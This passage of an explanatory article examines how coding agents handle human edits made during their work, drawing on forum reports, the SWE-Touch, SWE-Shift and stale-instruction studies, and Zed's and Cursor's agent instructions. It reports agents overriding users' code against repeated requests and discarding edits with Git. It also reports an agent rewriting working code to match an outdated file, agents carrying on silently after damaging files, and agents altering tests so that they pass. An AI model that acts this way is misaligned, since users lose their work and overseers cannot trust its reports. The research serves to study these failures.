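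Git therefore protects well against outdated copies, at least when people and agents change different lines. It protects much less against an agent that has read the person's latest version and then removes part of it, because Git handles that removal like any other change to the current file.

### Edits that disappear between requests

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have complained that the agent reverts changes they make between requests. In the forum thread *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a user describes asking for code that produces some text, correcting the wording by hand, and then asking for an extra feature. The agent often restored the old wording. Users in another thread, *Annoying agent behavior*, describe the same problem with configuration values and file paths. One adds that the agent ignores manual edits to its plan when it builds.

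In its replies to the complaints, Cursor called the problem a known issue. It explained that the agent receives a list of the user's manual changes and an instruction to leave alone anything the user has reverted, but that this instruction is "a guideline, not a hard rule" for the model. In reply to a third thread, *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits*, Cursor said that the agent can overwrite manual edits even when the new request is unrelated to that code.

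This points to regeneration, since a request for a new feature gives an agent no reason to prefer the old wording. But the user in the third thread also reported write operations that failed or hung, so the editor itself could have saved an outdated copy.

Cursor advises users to mention any manual edit in their next message and ask the agent to keep it. The agent's list of changes already includes the edit, but Cursor warns that the agent may still overwrite it if the user doesn't explicitly mention it. Cursor also suggests saving manual edits in Git first so they are easy to recover.

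The company's confirmation is good evidence that agents revert manual edits, but nobody in these threads counted the edits that agents left in place. One user said the reverts happened every time, and another said they happened too rarely to find a pattern.

A larger collection has the same limitation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases where an agent discarded the user's uncommitted work. In 56 reports, the model either ignored an explicit instruction or no longer had it in context because the software had shortened a long conversation. A request to keep a manual edit could get lost in the same way. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users can't rely on the agent to report the problem.

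### SWE-Touch: edits that conflict with the task

In SWE-Touch, Tan and colleagues had a simulated user change the code while an agent was repairing it. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Each task has tests that pass only if the agent fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

The researchers first ran three models on every bug and recorded which lines the models read and edited, to find where a repair was likely. A separate agent, which knew the correct repair, then wrote a small edit in or near those lines, changing seven lines on average. It was told to write something that a confident but mistaken developer might have written.

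One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. When a project used several databases, a renaming function saved its result to the wrong one. The simulated user added lines that skipped the renaming on every database except the default. These lines disable the function in the cases the bug report was about, though they look like a sensible precaution.

The researchers then checked three conditions:

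1. The correct repair passes the tests by itself.
2. The user's edit does not fix the bug by itself.
3. The correct repair and the user's edit together still fail.

The last condition means that an agent fails if it adds the right fix but leaves the edit alone. The model GLM 5.1 did this in the Django task and failed. Of the 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that met all three conditions. In another 42, the correct repair no longer fitted onto the edited code. The other eight had only a message from the user because the researchers found no suitable edit.

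During the test, the system waited until the agent read or changed the relevant lines. It then applied the edit and sent a message from the simulated user, up to three times. A language model wrote the messages. The first was friendly and confident, the second was firmer, and the third was an insistent demand that the agent stop reverting or rewriting the user's code.

Each model attempted the tasks three times without a user and three times with the conflicting edits:

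| Model | Solved alone (%) | Solved with conflicting edits (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
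| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average drop was 7.7 points. The two strongest models lost little here, but on DeepSWE, which has much longer tasks, Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8. The DeepSWE test used only 25 tasks.

Interruption alone doesn't explain the fall. As a control, the researchers gave seven of the models compatible edits, each a small correct step toward the repair. The models' average result fell by 0.1 points with these edits and by 7.2 points with conflicting edits.

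The compatible edit arrived once and the conflicting one up to three times, so the control isn't a perfect match. In a smaller test with a single conflicting edit, MiniMax M2.7 still lost 12 points, GPT 5.5 lost 3 and GLM 5.1 gained 1.5. The control also doesn't show whether the compatible edits survived, because an agent that deleted one and wrote its own version would still have solved the task.

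The edited code did more harm than the user's insistent messages. Four of the models were tested with each separately. Their results changed by between −2 and +3 points with only the messages, while all four did worse with only the edit, by 1 to 9.5 points.

### Overriding the user counted as success

The edits in SWE-Touch were deliberately wrong. To solve most of the tasks, an agent had to override the user's code, even after the user had told it three times to keep that code. In control terms, the bug report and tests set the target, the edit is a disturbance, and an agent scores higher by rejecting it. An agent may score poorly because it didn't notice the edit or because it did what the user asked. A good score doesn't show how the agent would treat a user who had legitimately changed their mind.

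To see how agents responded, the researchers examined ten runs from each model, divided as evenly as possible between successes and failures. After the final edit, GPT 5.5 acted against the user's code in 90% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 in 80%, and GLM 5.1 in 60%. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT 5.5's rate extends from about 55% to nearly 100%. Across all nine models, agents acted against the edit in 64 of 90 runs, and 18 of those runs still failed.

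The researchers also audited 526 failed runs on bugs that the same model had solved without a user. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. This does not contradict the previous figures, because the audit covered only failures and keeping the edit was a common way to fail. Neither figure is an estimate of how often coding agents override people.

The models also failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the user's conflicting code in 17.2% of its audited failures, while both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept it in more than 70% of theirs. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used Git commands to discard the user's edit and then rewrote the lines.

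In one run, Opus 4.8 described the user's messages as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent) and ignored them. It then wrote the correct fix but did not delete the code the user had added. The final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the user's edit, and the tests failed.

### Edits that the agent should keep

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changes the agents were supposed to respect. The 17 systems included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers saved an agent's state partway through a task and continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. The main score, paired success, normally requires the agent to succeed both times. After the change, the agent must finish the current task and preserve whatever is still valid.

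In ten of the 120 scenarios, a user adds valid code where the agent is about to work. In one of these, the agent had to fix how some parts of Astropy, a library for astronomers, inherit their documentation. A maintainer had meanwhile put the relevant code behind a lock that stops two processes from running it at once. GPT-5.6 Sol checked what had changed and who had changed it, read the new code, and made its fix inside the lock.

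On these ten scenarios, paired success was 63.5% for Kimi-K3 and 60.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, so newer agents can often work around a person's valid edit. The scores don't measure how often agents remove the user's code, because an agent also loses credit if it fails the undisturbed version.

The overall results include many changes that were not human edits, such as altered login sessions and outdated test results, and they look much worse. No system had any paired success in those two categories. Across all categories, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of undisturbed runs and 24.8% of changed ones.

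In a Django scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make two opposite database operations cancel out. While it worked, a collaborator added a function that controlled when such operations could be combined. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it and compared the operations directly. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check found that the collaborator's function was missing.

Another experiment in the same paper, relevant to regeneration, gave five of the systems three aids, adding them one at a time and keeping the earlier ones: the researchers told the agent that something had changed, let it read the current state, and removed its conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation brought the largest additional gain in four of the five systems. This is consistent with agents tending to reproduce what is in their history, although the result covers all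 kinds of changes, not just edits. Paired success stayed below 18% even with all three aids.

### Changes of mind sent as messages

A user can also change the request and leave the files alone, which is like turning the dial on a thermostat. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 website tasks and six models that are now fairly old. In one version, the user starts with a mistaken request and corrects it when the agent is about 60% of the way through. Agents that never received the correction almost never reached the right result. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right result more than half the time within about 15 actions of receiving the correction.

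Agents may accept a new request and still damage earlier work. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behavior on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. But among stages of work that failed their checks and were retried with feedback, only 15.4% became fully correct within two more attempts. Some repairs fixed one requirement but left another unmet, either because the agent had never finished it or because a later edit had broken it.

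### When the written target is out of date

Many projects contain an instruction file that coding agents read at the start of each session. For example, the file might specify Python's print function for reporting progress. If the team later switches the code to a logging system but forgets to update the file, the agent reads a target that no longer matches the team's changes. The file then plays the same role as the declared configuration in a reconciliation loop.

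Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects with this kind of mismatch and asked two agents to add a feature to each, without mentioning the disputed conventions. The agents followed the file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, also rewrote existing code to match the outdated file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, never rewrote existing code. It usually followed the file in its new code, but it pointed out the mismatch in 79 of 80 runs.

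Among the experiments, the Codex rewrites most closely match an automatic controller that restores a declared state. However, the researchers wrote both the code and the file before the runs, and nobody edited the code during them, so the experiment simulates human changes made earlier.

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to how the model receives each source. It receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less weight so that text planted in a file can't take over the agent. If this explanation is right, a correction carries less weight when a person edits the code than when they send a message. Cursor's advice to mention manual edits in the next message fits this explanation.

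The researchers then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the code and documentation conflict, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. This is strong evidence that the remedy works in such projects, but weaker evidence for the explanation, since a direct instruction might have worked whatever the cause.

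### Product instructions and running until a check passes

Some companies tell their coding agents to leave other people's changes alone. Zed, which makes a code editor, tells its agent not to "overwrite, remove, or revert" other people's changes unless the user asks, in standing instructions it publishes on a page called *Leaked Prompts*. Cursor's agent has a similar instruction about edits that the user has reverted. The instruction comes with a list of manual changes, which shows the agent that someone has edited the files.

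Zed also tells its agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the task. If a person's edit makes a test fail, this instruction could conflict with the one about leaving other people's changes alone. Zed reduces the conflict by telling the agent to report failed checks and fix the issues it caused. For errors that the code editor flags, the agent should make one or two focused attempts and then hand the problem to the user. This limits how long the agent keeps trying to correct an error, which integral action alone doesn't do.

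Zed instructs its agent not to re-read a file after editing it, because reading costs money and a failed edit produces an error anyway. That instruction could work against these safeguards, since re-reading would give the agent a chance to notice that a person had changed the file in the meantime.

An agent told to work until every test passes comes closest to having a setpoint. The tests are its sensor, so its response to a human edit depends on what they measure. If an edit breaks a test, the agent may undo it. An edit that no test covers produces no error, so the agent has no reason to undo it, but the tests also won't stop the agent from changing it. No test protected the collaborator's function in Django.

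A person who wants the software to behave differently can therefore change the test along with the code, just as an engineer using Argo CD commits the new value to Git. But unlike a thermostat, a coding agent may be able to change its own target. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that made tests pass by altering the tests instead of fixing the faulty code.

Because models don't reliably follow instructions, Zhong and colleagues moved the protection into the file system. Their software, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews and accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command did to the files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful effect. In the other three, the changes appeared to the agent to fit the task, but the user could still reject them before they reached the real files.
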